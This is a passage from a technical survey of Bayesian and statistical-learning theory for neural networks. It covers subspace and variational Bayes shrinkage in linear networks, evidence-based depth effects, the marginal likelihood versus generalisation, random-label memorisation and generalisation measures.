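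| Rank of true map | Maximum likelihood | Full Bayes | Subspace Bayes, S = 50 | Subspace Bayes, S = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0115 | 0.0050 | 0.0021 | 0.0043 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0075 | 0.0064 | 0.0075 |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

As with full Bayes, a simpler true map now gives a lower error. If the true map is zero and S = 50, about 12 of the 20 surplus components exceed the threshold and are kept, but most of them are much smaller than in the least-squares fit.

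### Why it seems to beat full Bayes

Subspace Bayes has an error no higher than that of full Bayes with true rank below 20 in four of its six entries in the table, and less than half that of full Bayes for the zero map with S = 50. Yet no method, including subspace Bayes, can have a lower expected error than full Bayes, averaged over weights drawn from the prior, whatever the sample size.

This is because λ describes the case where the true map stays fixed as n grows. Each singular value of that map is either zero or eventually much larger than 1/√n. Subspace Bayes does well in both cases, because it sets small components to zero and hardly changes large ones. It does less well when a true component has size about 1/√n, because it often deletes that component or shrinks it too much.

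The network y = bax, with one weight in each layer and S = 1, is small enough to check by direct integration. If the true product ba is zero, subspace Bayes has an expected error of 0.17/n nats, compared with 0.5/n for maximum likelihood. If the product is 2/√n, which is 0.008 at n = 60,000, the expected error of subspace Bayes rises to 0.73/n, while that of maximum likelihood is still 0.5/n. In this second case, subspace Bayes estimates the product as exactly zero on about 16% of training sets.

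A continuous prior gives no probability to a product of exactly zero, but at every n it gives some probability to products around 1/√n. Subspace Bayes loses enough there that it does no better than full Bayes on average. For a particular problem, the better method depends on whether the surplus components are exactly zero. If the true singular values fall off gradually, some of them will be near 1/√n at almost any sample size, and the favourable figures for low rank no longer describe the error.

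### Where the shrinkage is too weak

With 80 inputs, 80 outputs, one hidden unit and a true map of zero, subspace Bayes has an expected error of about 83/n nats. This is about half the error of maximum likelihood (152/n), but about twice that of full Bayes (40/n) and about 4% above the classical value (79.5/n).

Shrinkage of S = 80 suits a direction fixed in advance. But the fit, like maximum likelihood, selects the noisiest direction, for which nγ² averages about 305. The shrinkage factor is then 1 − 80/305, so 74% of a component made only of noise remains. With 20 hidden units and only 30 outputs, however, many of the surplus components are ordinary, and S is large enough to remove them.

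For a network with one output and one hidden unit there is no choice of output direction, and one can say exactly when subspace Bayes dominates maximum likelihood, meaning that its expected error is lower whatever the true weights are. Before we replace negative factors with zero, the expected squared error of the M fitted coefficients, in units of 1/n, is

M − S[2(M − 2) − S] · E[1/(nγ²)]

where γ is the length of the least-squares coefficient vector. Maximum likelihood has an error of M, so the method does no worse if S is at most 2(M − 2), and using the positive part makes it strictly better.

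- If we integrate out the M input weights, S = M and the condition is M ≥ 4.
- If we integrate out the single output weight, S = 1 and the condition is M ≥ 3.

With three inputs and S = 3, the bracket is negative and maximum likelihood is better when the true weights are large. With one or two inputs, no estimator dominates maximum likelihood. Both conditions are theorems for uncorrelated inputs and known noise variance. Extending them to correlated inputs or several outputs would be conjecture, because the James–Stein argument covers one vector of means with equal noise, not a choice among singular directions. The longer journal version, *Generalization Performance of Subspace Bayes Approach in Linear Neural Networks* (2006), discusses domination over maximum likelihood and derives the training error.

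### Variational Bayes gives the same shrinkage

Variational Bayes is a more common way to avoid sampling. It replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution, here one in which A and B are independent, chosen to minimise the divergence from the simpler distribution to the true posterior. Each layer's distribution is then Gaussian, so an algorithm can update the two in turn. *Variational Bayes Solution of Linear Neural Networks and Its Generalization Performance* (Nakajima and Watanabe, 2007) proved that for large n this too amounts to positive-part James–Stein shrinkage of each singular component.

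In *Theoretical Analysis of Bayesian Matrix Factorization*, Nakajima and Sugiyama (2011) extended the result to any sample size. They estimate a low-rank matrix BA from a noisy copy, which is the problem the linear network reduces to when its inputs are uncorrelated. As the priors become flat, the factor approaches 1 − S/(nγ²), where S is the larger of M and N. Subspace Bayes gives the same factor when it integrates out the layer with more weights per hidden unit. If the priors have standard deviations c_A and c_B, and M = N, the singular value shrinks by a further 1/(n c_A c_B), which is negligible next to the threshold of √(S/n) when n is large.

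Flat priors cause shrinkage here, although in most models a flat prior leaves the maximum-likelihood estimate unchanged. Nakajima and Sugiyama attribute this to unidentifiability. A flat prior on a and b separately is not flat on their product. A flat prior on the product would require a density on (a, b) proportional to √(a² + b²), which vanishes at the origin. Compared with that density, a flat one puts more probability near the origin and so favours small products.

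Their smallest example has one weight in each layer and one noisy observation of the product, with noise variance 1. The table shows the estimates from different methods when the observation is 1, 2 or 3.

| Method | Observed 1 | Observed 2 | Observed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Full Bayes, nearly flat priors | 0.92 | 1.93 | 2.95 |
| Variational Bayes, nearly flat priors | 0 | 1.50 | 2.67 |
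| Full Bayes, fitted prior variances | 0.00 | 1.25 | 2.58 |
| Variational Bayes, fitted prior variances | 0 | 0 | 2.28 |
| Most probable weights, fitted prior variances | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subspace Bayes gives the same estimates as variational Bayes with flat priors. Both shrink the estimates much more than full Bayes does with the same priors. The variational method does so because it uses a single Gaussian to approximate a posterior with two ridges, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative. The best Gaussian is centred at zero, between the ridges, when the observation is 1 or less, and on one of the ridges when it is above 1.

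The last row shows why empirical Bayes needs integration. If one maximises the posterior density over the weights and the prior variances together, the density increases without limit as all of them approach zero, because a narrower prior has a higher peak. The method therefore returns zero unless the algorithm gets stuck on the way. Subspace Bayes avoids this collapse by integrating over one layer.

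Fitting the prior variances of both layers variationally gives stronger shrinkage, which would help in the 80 × 80 example. Nakajima and Sugiyama proved that this method removes every component with √n · γ below √M + √N. For 80 inputs and 80 outputs, this means every component with nγ² below 320, which is the upper edge of the Marchenko–Pastur law for pure noise. The actual threshold for a square matrix is higher, at nγ² of about 4.9M, or 394 in this example. Noise would almost never reach it, but the method would also remove any true component below it.

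The theory assumes independent Gaussian noise and a matrix with no missing entries, so it does not cover recommender systems that predict missing ratings. It also assumes that all columns of A and B are independent under the variational distribution, which is a stronger condition than usual.

*Empirical Bayes Matrix Factorization* (2018) fits the shape of the prior as well as its width. It estimates the prior from a chosen family of distributions by maximum marginal likelihood, then uses it to shrink the entries of the factors. If most entries are zero and a few are large, the fitted prior can shrink the small ones heavily and leave the large ones nearly unchanged, which a Gaussian prior with a single variance cannot do.

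### How much the fitted hyperparameters matter

Subspace Bayes treats its fitted weights as if they were known. The running example has 600 such weights with S = 50 and 1,000 with S = 30. *Bayes Estimators with Performance Comparable to Empirical Bayes Estimators* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies the same weakness in ordinary linear regression, where the prior has only two hyperparameters.

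They simulated 100 systems with 20 coefficients each and 80 measurements. Empirical Bayes had a mean squared error of 0.0210, compared with 0.0315 for maximum likelihood. They then kept one fitted hyperparameter fixed and changed the other, which ranges between 0 and 1, by up to 0.06. Even small changes raised the error noticeably.

The remedy is an ordinary Bayes estimator with one fixed weighting function in place of the family of priors. This function is the upper envelope of the family's weighting functions at each setting of the coefficients. For large samples, the estimator has the same mean squared error as empirical Bayes, to the order at which either differs from maximum likelihood. A small error δ in a hyperparameter changes this estimator only in proportion to δ², but can change empirical Bayes in proportion to δ. The proof holds the number of coefficients fixed and assumes that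 the data can identify the regression coefficients, so it does not cover a network with surplus hidden units.

### Nonlinear activations

Nakajima and Watanabe expected nonlinear activations to raise the error of subspace Bayes. A surplus linear unit can fit noise only by varying its direction, while a nonlinear unit can also vary the shape of its function. For example, the pairs of steep tanh units can form a bump around a few noisy points. The degree of shrinkage S counts integrated weights and does not measure this extra flexibility.

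Half of the method survives in exact form. In a nonlinear network, the outputs are still linear in the last layer's weights once all the earlier weights are fixed. With Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, the posterior over the last layer is therefore an explicit Gaussian, a fact that *Amortising Inference and Meta-Learning Priors in Neural Networks* (2026) takes as its starting point. Suppose the prior variance is τ², the noise variance is σ², and Φ is the matrix of last-hidden-layer activations, with one row per example. The n training targets for one output then have a joint Gaussian distribution with covariance

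τ²ΦΦᵀ + σ²I

so one can calculate the marginal likelihood and maximise it over the earlier weights. But these now lie inside Φ, behind the activation, and the likelihood no longer splits into singular components. The maximisation has to be numerical, and there is no formula for the threshold or the expected error. Integrating out the first layer with the last one fixed, the other version of subspace Bayes, has no closed form at all.

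Other recent methods apply Bayesian averaging to only part of a network. *Partial Trace-Class Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) includes a version that first trains the whole network in the usual way. It then ranks the units of the last hidden layer by the sum of their squared incoming weights and biases, and makes the output weights of the top-ranked units Bayesian. The other weights keep their trained values, which were not chosen by maximising a marginal likelihood, so the James–Stein result does not cover them.

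Laplace-LoRA, a method for language models, is closer to empirical Bayes. LoRA fine-tunes a large model by adding low-rank updates to some of its weight matrices. Laplace-LoRA fits a Gaussian posterior over the weights of these updates and tunes the prior's variance by maximising an approximate marginal likelihood. According to *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (Edeling and Coveney, 2026), it makes a fine-tuned model less overconfident.

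### Fitting a prior variance in a subspace

Edeling and Coveney's own method restricts empirical Bayes to a few directions in weight space. They start from a trained network and approximate the posterior near its weights with a Gaussian. The prior has one variance, σ₀², for all the weights. When they fitted σ₀² by empirical Bayes in the full weight space, the estimate was far too large. They attribute this to the many directions in which the data barely constrain the weights.

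Their equation for the best σ₀² makes the reason visible. It is equivalent to

σ₀² = (squared length of the trained weights) / Σⱼ cⱼ

where cⱼ is the fraction of the prior variance in direction j that the data remove. A direction that the data determine well has cⱼ close to 1, and a flat one has cⱼ close to 0. In the full space, flat directions add to the numerator but hardly at all to the denominator. Suppose a million weights have a typical size of 0.01, so their squares add up to 100, and the data determine 100 directions. Then σ₀² is about 1, although the average squared weight is only 0.0001. At a true maximum of the posterior, the prior would have pulled the weights in flat directions to zero, and they would not inflate the numerator. Trained weights, which Edeling and Coveney use in place of that maximum, need not be zero there.

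They therefore keep only the directions in which the loss curves most sharply, and apply the equation to the part of the trained weights that lies in this subspace. They use the marginal likelihood to set the prior variance, but choose the number of directions with held-out data, adding one direction at a time until the network's 90% prediction intervals contain at least 90% of the held-out examples.

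Their best regression results also required a change to Bayes' rule. The standard posterior uses the total loss over the n examples, so it becomes narrower as n grows. They used the average loss instead, which keeps the width about the same for any n. On a curve with 50 noisy training points and a network of 2,701 weights, two directions were enough with the average loss, compared with 31 for the standard posterior. With 1,000 points, two were still enough with the average loss, but the standard posterior needed 43 and its predictions had become much worse. On a concrete-strength data set, with about a million weights, three directions were enough with the average loss, while the standard posterior still covered only about 60% of the held-out examples with 50 directions.

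These experiments measure whether prediction intervals are wide enough, not the expected error that James–Stein shrinkage reduces. The coverage figures also come from the same held-out examples that were used to choose the number of directions. The average-loss version did badly in a third test, on a recurrent network that generates molecules as strings of characters. The unmodified network produced 8,692 valid strings out of 10,000. When Edeling and Coveney drew weights from the average-loss posterior with three directions, only 4,435 strings were valid, compared with 8,732 for the standard posterior.

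## Depth, width and evidence in Bayesian linear networks

The λ/n formulas describe a fixed network as the number of examples grows. Large networks often have more weights than examples, so theorists also study limits in which the number of examples, the input dimension, the width and sometimes the depth grow together. If the width goes to infinity first, a deep linear network makes the same Bayesian predictions as ordinary linear regression. But if the depth and the number of examples grow along with the width, the hidden layers change the predictions, and their effect is close to that of fitting a prior by empirical Bayes.

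### Directions that the training data miss

*Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (Hanin and Zlokapa, 2023) solves the Bayesian problem exactly for linear networks with one output and L = D − 1 hidden layers. Such a network computes θ·x, where the vector θ is the product of all the weight matrices. Each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ² divided by the number of inputs to its layer. The analysis assumes no noise, so the posterior contains only weights that interpolate the training data, meaning that they reproduce every target exactly. It also assumes fewer examples than input dimensions, n < M, because otherwise only one θ could fit.

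With 1,000 examples and 2,000 inputs, the training inputs span a 1,000-dimensional space. A new input x splits into a part x∥ inside that space and a part x⊥ orthogonal to it. The training data determine θ·x∥ exactly, and it equals θ̂·x, where θ̂ is the shortest vector that fits the data. The prior treats all directions alike, so the posterior for θ·x⊥ is symmetric around zero. The average prediction is therefore θ̂·x at every depth, and depth can change only how widely the predictions spread around it.

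Without hidden layers, the entries of θ are independent under the prior, and the fit along x∥ does not affect the spread along x⊥. A hidden layer makes the entries dependent. With the later layers fixed, they are independent Gaussians whose common variance depends on the size of the later weights. Large coefficients inside the spanned space therefore make large coefficients outside it more probable.

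There is a natural guess for their size. The n spanned directions share a squared length of ‖θ̂‖², an average of ‖θ̂‖²/n each. If the other M − n directions have coefficients of the same average size, predictions along x⊥ should have variance

‖θ̂‖² ‖x⊥‖² / n

Hanin and Zlokapa proved that, for large n and M, choosing τ² to maximise the evidence gives exactly this predictive distribution, whatever the depth and widths. One can check this directly when there are no hidden layers, because the evidence is then the density of n independent Gaussian coefficients with variance τ²/M, which is highest when τ²/M equals the average of their squares.

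### Effective depth

A network with a fixed prior can also arrive at this variance if it is deep enough. Set τ² = 1, so that the prior gives each entry of θ an average square of 1/M, and let ν = M‖θ̂‖²/n be the factor by which the data suggest multiplying that. Each hidden layer of width H multiplies the common variance by a random factor with mean 1 and variance 2/H. On a logarithmic scale, L layers give the prior an uncertainty of about 2L/H. The n observed coefficients determine the same quantity with an uncertainty of about 2/n. The ratio of the two is

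effective depth = nL/H

which is the number of hidden layers times the number of examples, divided by the width. With 10 hidden layers, 1,000 examples and a width of 5,000, it is 2. When the ratio is small, the prior is much more certain than the data and the network keeps the prior's value. When it is large, the data determine the scale.

Hanin and Zlokapa motivate the definition differently. They argue heuristically that a product of L random matrices of width H has rank roughly H/L, so the prior has about H/L degrees of freedom. In the example, the prior has about 500 degrees of freedom, half the number of training examples (1,000).

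Their theorem for a fixed number of hidden layers gives the scale that the network ends up with, relative to the prior's, as ν/(1 + t), where t solves

(1 + t)(1 + tn/H)^L = ν

If n is small compared with H, the second factor is close to e^(t × effective depth). The network's predictions then depend on depth, width and number of examples only through the effective depth.

The table applies this formula to n = 1,000, M = 2,000 and H = 5,000, with ν = 4. The evidence column shows how far the log evidence falls below its maximum, leaving out terms of order ln n.

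| Hidden layers | Effective depth | Scale in unseen directions | Shortfall in log evidence (nats) | Evidence-maximising τ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 807 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.38 | 562 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.65 | 172 | 1.13 |
| 100 | 20 | 3.75 | 23 | 1.01 |

The last column is ν^(1/D). In a shallow network the best τ² depends on the data, but as depth grows it approaches 1 for any data set.

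### Depth instead of a fitted prior

This gives Hanin and Zlokapa's main theorem in the limit where n, H and L all go to infinity in fixed proportions, with τ² = 1. The predictive distribution then becomes the same as that of a shallow network whose τ² maximises the evidence. A network of fixed depth with τ² = 1 generally has evidence smaller by a factor exponential in the width. Choosing the wrong ratio of depth to width reduces the evidence by only a constant factor and doesn't change the limiting predictions.

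Empirical Bayes picks a single best value for the prior's scale, whereas a deep network averages over many values. The product of the later layers' weights acts as a hyperparameter with its own broad prior, which narrows after conditioning on the data. This makes the deep network less sensitive to a poor choice of τ². For example, with 100 hidden layers and τ² = 1.1, the prior scale is 1.1¹⁰¹, or about 15,000. But the formula above, with ν replaced by ν/τ^(2D), gives a posterior scale of 6.4, compared with the value of 4 indicated by the data.

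The equivalence applies only to the overall scale of θ, a single number. Subspace Bayes fits a whole layer of weights and shrinks each singular component by its own factor. In the setting of the equivalence, the network fits the targets exactly, so there is no shrinkage.

This limits what "optimal" predictions can mean. The squared error of the average prediction is the same in every row of the table, although the log evidence differs by nearly 800 nats. Depth improves the stated uncertainty. Suppose the true scale of the unseen coefficients is 4 and a new input lies entirely outside the spanned space. Predicting with a scale of 1 then loses 0.81 nats per example compared with the correct scale, and ten hidden layers reduce the loss to 0.05. Hanin and Zlokapa studied only Bayesian inference in linear networks, and leave gradient descent to future work.

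### Other Bayesian theories of linear networks

Li and Sompolinsky (2020), in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, had already treated the case where n and H grow in proportion at a fixed depth. They integrate out the weights one layer at a time and approximate each integral by its largest contribution. An infinitely wide network predicts with a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs, and this kernel does not depend on the targets. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, summarise Li and Sompolinsky's result by saying that at finite width the trained network acts as if only the overall scale of that kernel had changed. For one output, this agrees with the picture of a single adjustable scale.

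*Contrasting random and learned features in deep Bayesian linear regression* (Zavatone-Veth, Tong and Pehlevan, 2022) uses the replica trick, a non-rigorous averaging method from statistical physics. The training data come from a "teacher", a function of known form that the network must learn. According to Helias and colleagues, feature learning in that setting affects the generalisation error only at second order or higher in the expansion around the simple limit.

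With several outputs, a hidden layer can also improve the average prediction. Suzuki and Suzuki (2024), in *Optimal Criterion for Feature Learning of Two-Layer Linear Neural Network*, choose the first layer by minimising the training error over all outputs plus a penalty that counts the layer's effective degrees of freedom. They then fit the second layer by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on squared weights. If the outputs' true coefficient vectors point in similar directions, the first layer can enlarge those directions, so that ridge regression shrinks them less and the others more.

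Let μᵢ be the strength of the signal in direction i, averaged over the outputs, and let σ² be the noise variance. Up to constants, the expected squared error per output is at most

Σᵢ min(σ²/n, μᵢ)

A strong direction adds σ²/n to the error, which is the error from estimating one coefficient, and a weak one adds no more than its own signal. Under further conditions, including that the μᵢ decline rapidly, no estimator can improve on this error by more than a constant factor. Suzuki and Suzuki give examples in which this error goes to zero while that of plain ridge regression does not. With a single output, one could not tell which directions matter. In practice, the criterion would have to replace the usual training objective.

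### Nonlinear networks with about as many examples as units

Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues (2025) proved in *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* that depth can become almost irrelevant in nonlinear networks. In their setting, a teacher network with random Gaussian weights labels random Gaussian inputs, and all widths and the number of examples grow in proportion. A student with the same architecture is given the distribution of the teacher's weights, but not their values, and makes the best possible Bayesian predictions.

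The proof removes the hidden layers one at a time, starting from the output. Suppose the weighted sums entering a layer have variance q, and let Z be a standard Gaussian. Split the activation φ into its best linear approximation, with slope ρ = E[φ′(√q Z)], and a remainder with variance

ε = E[φ²(√q Z)] − qρ²

The remainder is uncorrelated with the linear part. Camilli and colleagues show that replacing the remainder with independent Gaussian noise leaves the information the data carry about the teacher almost unchanged. Repeating this step removes every hidden layer and leaves a generalised linear model, whose output depends on the inputs through one weighted sum plus noise. Its optimal generalisation error matches that of the deep network in the limit.

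If the activation is the error function, an S-shaped curve like tanh, these averages have closed forms. With one hidden layer and q = 1, the remainder then makes up 8.6% of the output variance. With two hidden layers, it makes up 12.4%. A student in this regime has too few examples to learn the remainder, so its error stays at or above this level.

The reduction holds somewhat beyond the proportional regime. If d is the smallest layer width, the difference in information per example is at most of order

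(1 + √(n/d) + n/d) / √d

which vanishes as long as n is much smaller than d^(3/2). For widths of 10,000 that means far fewer than a million examples, while a single weight matrix between two such layers has 100 million entries. The theorem requires an odd activation with bounded first and second derivatives, which excludes the ReLU. It also compares two separate learning problems, each with its own teacher, so it does not give the error of a linear model trained on the deep teacher's data.

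### About as many examples as weights

The remainder becomes learnable when the number of examples is comparable to the number of weights, that is, of order d². *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) analyses this case for the same kind of matched teacher and student, with more general activations and any fixed number of hidden layers.

They found that the optimal student changes abruptly as data accumulate. With few examples, its hidden weights do not resemble the teacher's, and a well-chosen fixed kernel performs about as well. Past a threshold the student "specialises", meaning that individual hidden units begin to match units of the teacher. In a deep network each layer has its own transition, and the layers nearest the input specialise first. The student needs more data when the teacher is deeper.

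An experiment with 150 inputs and 75 hidden units shows the benefit of specialisation. The optimally trained network had 11,325 weights and reached a lower error than a model that trained only the output weights on 33,750 fixed random features, about three times as many. To get this result, however, Barbier and colleagues started the sampler close to the teacher's weights, which are unknown in real problems. From an ordinary start, training algorithms can get stuck in the solution without specialisation. Whether they do depends on the teacher, in particular on whether its output weights take only a few discrete values.

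When n is of order d, the best student treats the nonlinearity as noise, and when n is of order d², it can recover the teacher's units. Barbier and colleagues suggest that large language models are closer to the second case, because compute-optimal training increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. This comparison covers only the ratio of data to weights. Text is very different from random Gaussian inputs, and no teacher of the same architecture produced it.

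### What one gradient step adds

Bayesian theories describe the weights after learning, but not how training reaches them. In *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026) instead study a single step of gradient descent from random weights. They scale the output so that hidden layers change noticeably even at infinite width.

Let K be the n × n matrix of inner products between training inputs, divided by M. At the start of training, the representations in every hidden layer have this same matrix of inner products. After one step with learning rate η, the matrix for hidden layer ℓ is

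K + (η²/n²)(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²) K y yᵀ K

where y holds the training targets. The step adds one direction, aligned with the targets, and adds more of it in later layers. The sum of squares is 1 for the first hidden layer and 385 for the tenth. In one of their settings with 5,000 inputs, an effect that requires a learning rate of 224 in the first layer requires only 11 in the tenth.

Bhandarkar and Hanin then fit a ridge regression to the hidden representations. Its predictions are those of ridge regression on the original inputs, multiplied by a constant of at least 1, because the added direction otherwise cancels. The constant partly undoes the shrinkage from the ridge penalty, which lowers the bias and increases the effect of noise. If the penalty is zero, the constant is 1, so one step does not change the predictions of an interpolating fit, much as depth leaves the average Bayesian prediction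 unchanged.

Whether the trade helps depends on the inputs. If they have equal variance in all directions, no learning rate, layer or penalty beats ordinary ridge regression with the best penalty. Suppose instead that one direction has variance 1 + γ and the others have variance 1. Let ρ, between −1 and 1, measure how well the true coefficients align with that direction, and let σ² be the noise variance. With n/M = 0.2 and γ = 10, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that a first step gives an advantage when ρ²/σ² lies between 0.13 and 0.48. Their result does not cover how the features change during the rest of training.

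### Does higher evidence mean lower error?

Hanin and Zlokapa treat maximal evidence as a principled reason to prefer deep networks. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, dispute the general premise. The log evidence is a sum of one term per example:

ln p(z₁, …, zₙ) = Σᵢ ln p(zᵢ | z₁, …, zᵢ₋₁)

The log evidence is a sum of terms, each measuring how well the model predicts one example from the ones before it. Generalisation after training on n examples depends on how well the model predicts example n + 1, but the evidence gives the first prediction, made from the prior alone, the same weight as the last.

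In the example with one weight and four measurements, increasing the prior variance from 1 to 100 reduced the evidence by a factor of six. Yet the wider prior has half the generalisation error of the narrower one if the true weight is 1, and more than twice the error if the true weight is 0.5.

Lotfi and colleagues constructed a case where the preference is wrong over a large range of sample sizes. They generated data from a sum of sines and cosines up to the ninth frequency, with coefficients that fall off at higher frequencies. One model included all nine frequencies and the other only the first three, and both had the same broad prior on every coefficient. With 100 examples, the three-frequency model had a log evidence of 53.8, compared with 28.9 for the nine-frequency model, although it fitted the true function much worse. The nine-frequency model predicted new points better after about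 50 examples, but its evidence did not overtake the smaller model's until 297 examples. Giving the larger model a prior that also falls off with frequency removed the problem.

They found a similar pattern in 25 convolutional and residual networks trained on the image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a narrow prior on the weights, the networks with higher estimated evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. As they widened the prior, the correlation became negative, though test accuracy hardly changed. Part of the failure may come from estimating the evidence with the Laplace approximation, which fits one Gaussian around the trained weights and penalises every extra parameter, even those that make the functions no more complex.

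Fitting the prior's variance separately for each layer, by maximising the evidence, made the correlation positive again. Fitting a single variance for the whole network left it negative among the plain convolutional networks. This supports empirical Bayes, but Lotfi and colleagues know of no rule for how many hyperparameters to fit, and fitting too many causes overfitting. When they let a small neural network set the mean of a Gaussian-process prior and trained it by maximising the evidence, the model fitted the training points closely but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. Subspace Bayes carries the same risk, because the evidence penalises only the parameters one integrates over.

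Their partial remedy, the conditional marginal likelihood, drops the terms for the first examples. It correctly favoured the nine-frequency model. It also correlated with test accuracy for both narrow and wide priors, except among the largest convolutional networks, whose predictions were overconfident.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, replied that the conditional version can fail in the same way. It still adds up predictions made at different sample sizes, so it can favour a model that predicts well from little data but badly from more. This happens when the model whose prior suits the data better is also further from the true process. Kirsch built a small binary regression task that shows this failure. The measures eventually agree, but this can take a great deal of data. *A Critical Exploration of "Bayesian Model Selection, Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization in Neural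 Networks"*, a later post for the ICLR machine-learning conference, also questions how well the conditional version applies to deep learning.

Fortuin (2026), in slides for a workshop on model choice, states the limitation more generally, saying that simplicity has no practical universal definition and can only be defined relative to a prior or a way of representing models. On that view, the evidence compares whole priors, and it favours deep linear networks because their prior does not fix the scale of θ. This is a good reason to trust these networks' uncertainty estimates when the scale is unknown.

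Maximising the evidence does not guarantee a small error. Hanin and Zlokapa calculate the expected squared error for n training examples with M input dimensions, where the inputs have equal variance in all directions and the targets have noise of variance σ². Even for the evidence-maximising posterior, the error includes a term σ²/(1 − n/M). When M is 2,000, this term is 2σ² at 1,000 examples and 20σ² at 1,900. It diverges as n approaches M, which is an example of double descent. The posterior maximises the evidence only among models that fit the noise exactly, and all of these models predict badly when n is close to M.

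## How generalisation bounds fare on trained deep networks

Bounds computed from a deep network's architecture or weights are usually vacuous, and some increase while the actual error falls. Since 2017, researchers have obtained informative bounds for networks with millions of weights by either modifying the network or keeping some data out of its training. Such a bound can therefore certify a model without explaining why training found it.

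### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained standard image classifiers on the true labels and then on random ones, with the same learning rate and other settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network can fit them only by memorising. The table gives percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes. None of these runs used weight decay or data augmentation.

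| Network | Weights | Test, true labels | Training, random labels | Test, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers of 512 | 1,735,178 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
| One hidden layer of 512 | 1,209,866 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true ones. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels without dropout or weight decay, and 91.2% with both. On CIFAR-10, however, weight decay stopped the small AlexNet from fitting random labels.

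Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + M weights can fit any targets on n distinct inputs of dimension M. The construction projects the inputs onto a direction in which their values all differ, and places one ReLU threshold just below each value. Each ReLU is then active only for its own example and those with larger values, so we can solve for the output weights one example at a time. For the CIFAR-10 images, which they cropped to 28 × 28 pixels with three colour channels, this takes 102,352 weights.

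The experiment rules out any informative bound that takes the same value for true and random labels. With random labels the small Inception network has a gap of 90 percentage points, so a valid bound of this kind must allow about 90% on the true labels too, where the actual error is 14%. Three well-known quantities fail in this way:

- The VC dimension depends only on the class of functions.
- Rademacher complexity depends on the class and the training inputs but not on their labels. It is close to its maximum for a class that can fit random labels, so the bound is vacuous.
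- Uniform stability, the most that replacing one training example can ever change the loss on any example, depends only on the training algorithm.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why it does not help to consider only the part of the class that training reaches. If that part were small and simple, the gap between training and test error would be small, so the unavoidable test error on random labels would show up as training error too. But the networks fit random labels almost perfectly, so the part that training reaches cannot be that simple.

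Bounds that use the trained weights, the margins or the labels are not ruled out, because their values can differ between the two training runs. Zhang and colleagues doubted that weight norms explain the difference, and gave an example from a model that is linear in its weights. On handwritten digits, the smallest-norm fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After wavelet preprocessing, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because preprocessing also changes the length of the input vectors, and norm-based bounds depend on that length as well as on the norm of the weights.

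Explicit regularisation doesn't explain the results on true labels either. Without any regularisation, the ImageNet network still classified 59.8% of test images correctly, compared with 77.8% with all the regularisers and 0.1% for random guessing.

### Comparing complexity measures

A bound that is far too large might still rank networks correctly by their generalisation gap. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested this for more than 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They chose three values for each of seven settings: depth, width, batch size, learning rate, dropout, weight decay and optimiser. They then trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 for each of the 3⁷ = 2,187 combinations. Repeated runs and a second dataset, of house-number images, brought the total above 10,000 networks. They trained every network to nearly the same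 training loss, since otherwise that loss alone could predict the gap.

For each pair of networks, they checked whether the one with the larger measure also had the larger gap. The rank correlation is the fraction of pairs in the right order minus the fraction in the wrong order. The "single-setting" column averages this correlation over groups of networks that differ in only one setting.

| Measure | All pairs | Single-setting | Depth only |
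|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm bound | −0.537 | −0.434 | −0.908 |
| Distance from initial weights | −0.263 | −0.341 | 0.526 |
| VC-dimension bound | −0.251 | −0.154 | −0.909 |
| Frobenius norm of the weights | 0.073 | 0.052 | 0.330 |
| PAC-Bayes bound | 0.293 | 0.360 | 0.546 |
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.311 | 0.934 |
| Sharpness, scaled by weight size | 0.484 | 0.516 | 0.824 |

The spectral-norm bound, which multiplies the spectral norms of the layers, ordered only about 23% of pairs correctly. Deeper networks in this collection had smaller gaps, but the bound grows with depth. More dropout also usually reduced the gap while the norms increased. Scaled sharpness, which measures how far one can perturb the weights in proportion to their size before the training error rises, ordered about 74% of pairs correctly.

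The single-setting column helps identify measures that score well by accident. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth and otherwise at random would score 0.362 over all pairs, almost as high as the path norm (which combines the weights along every path from input to output). But its single-setting score would be only 0.11, compared with 0.311 for the path norm.

A bound that correlates negatively with the generalisation gap can still be true, because every network can satisfy an upper bound that ranks them badly. But such a bound has not identified what made these networks generalise. A good correlation is weaker evidence that a bound has identified the cause, since a measure can track the gap without causing it, and all the networks here were image classifiers of one general design. *NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (2020) describes a follow-up contest in which participants submitted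 their own measures for predicting the gap.

### Bounds that grow with more data

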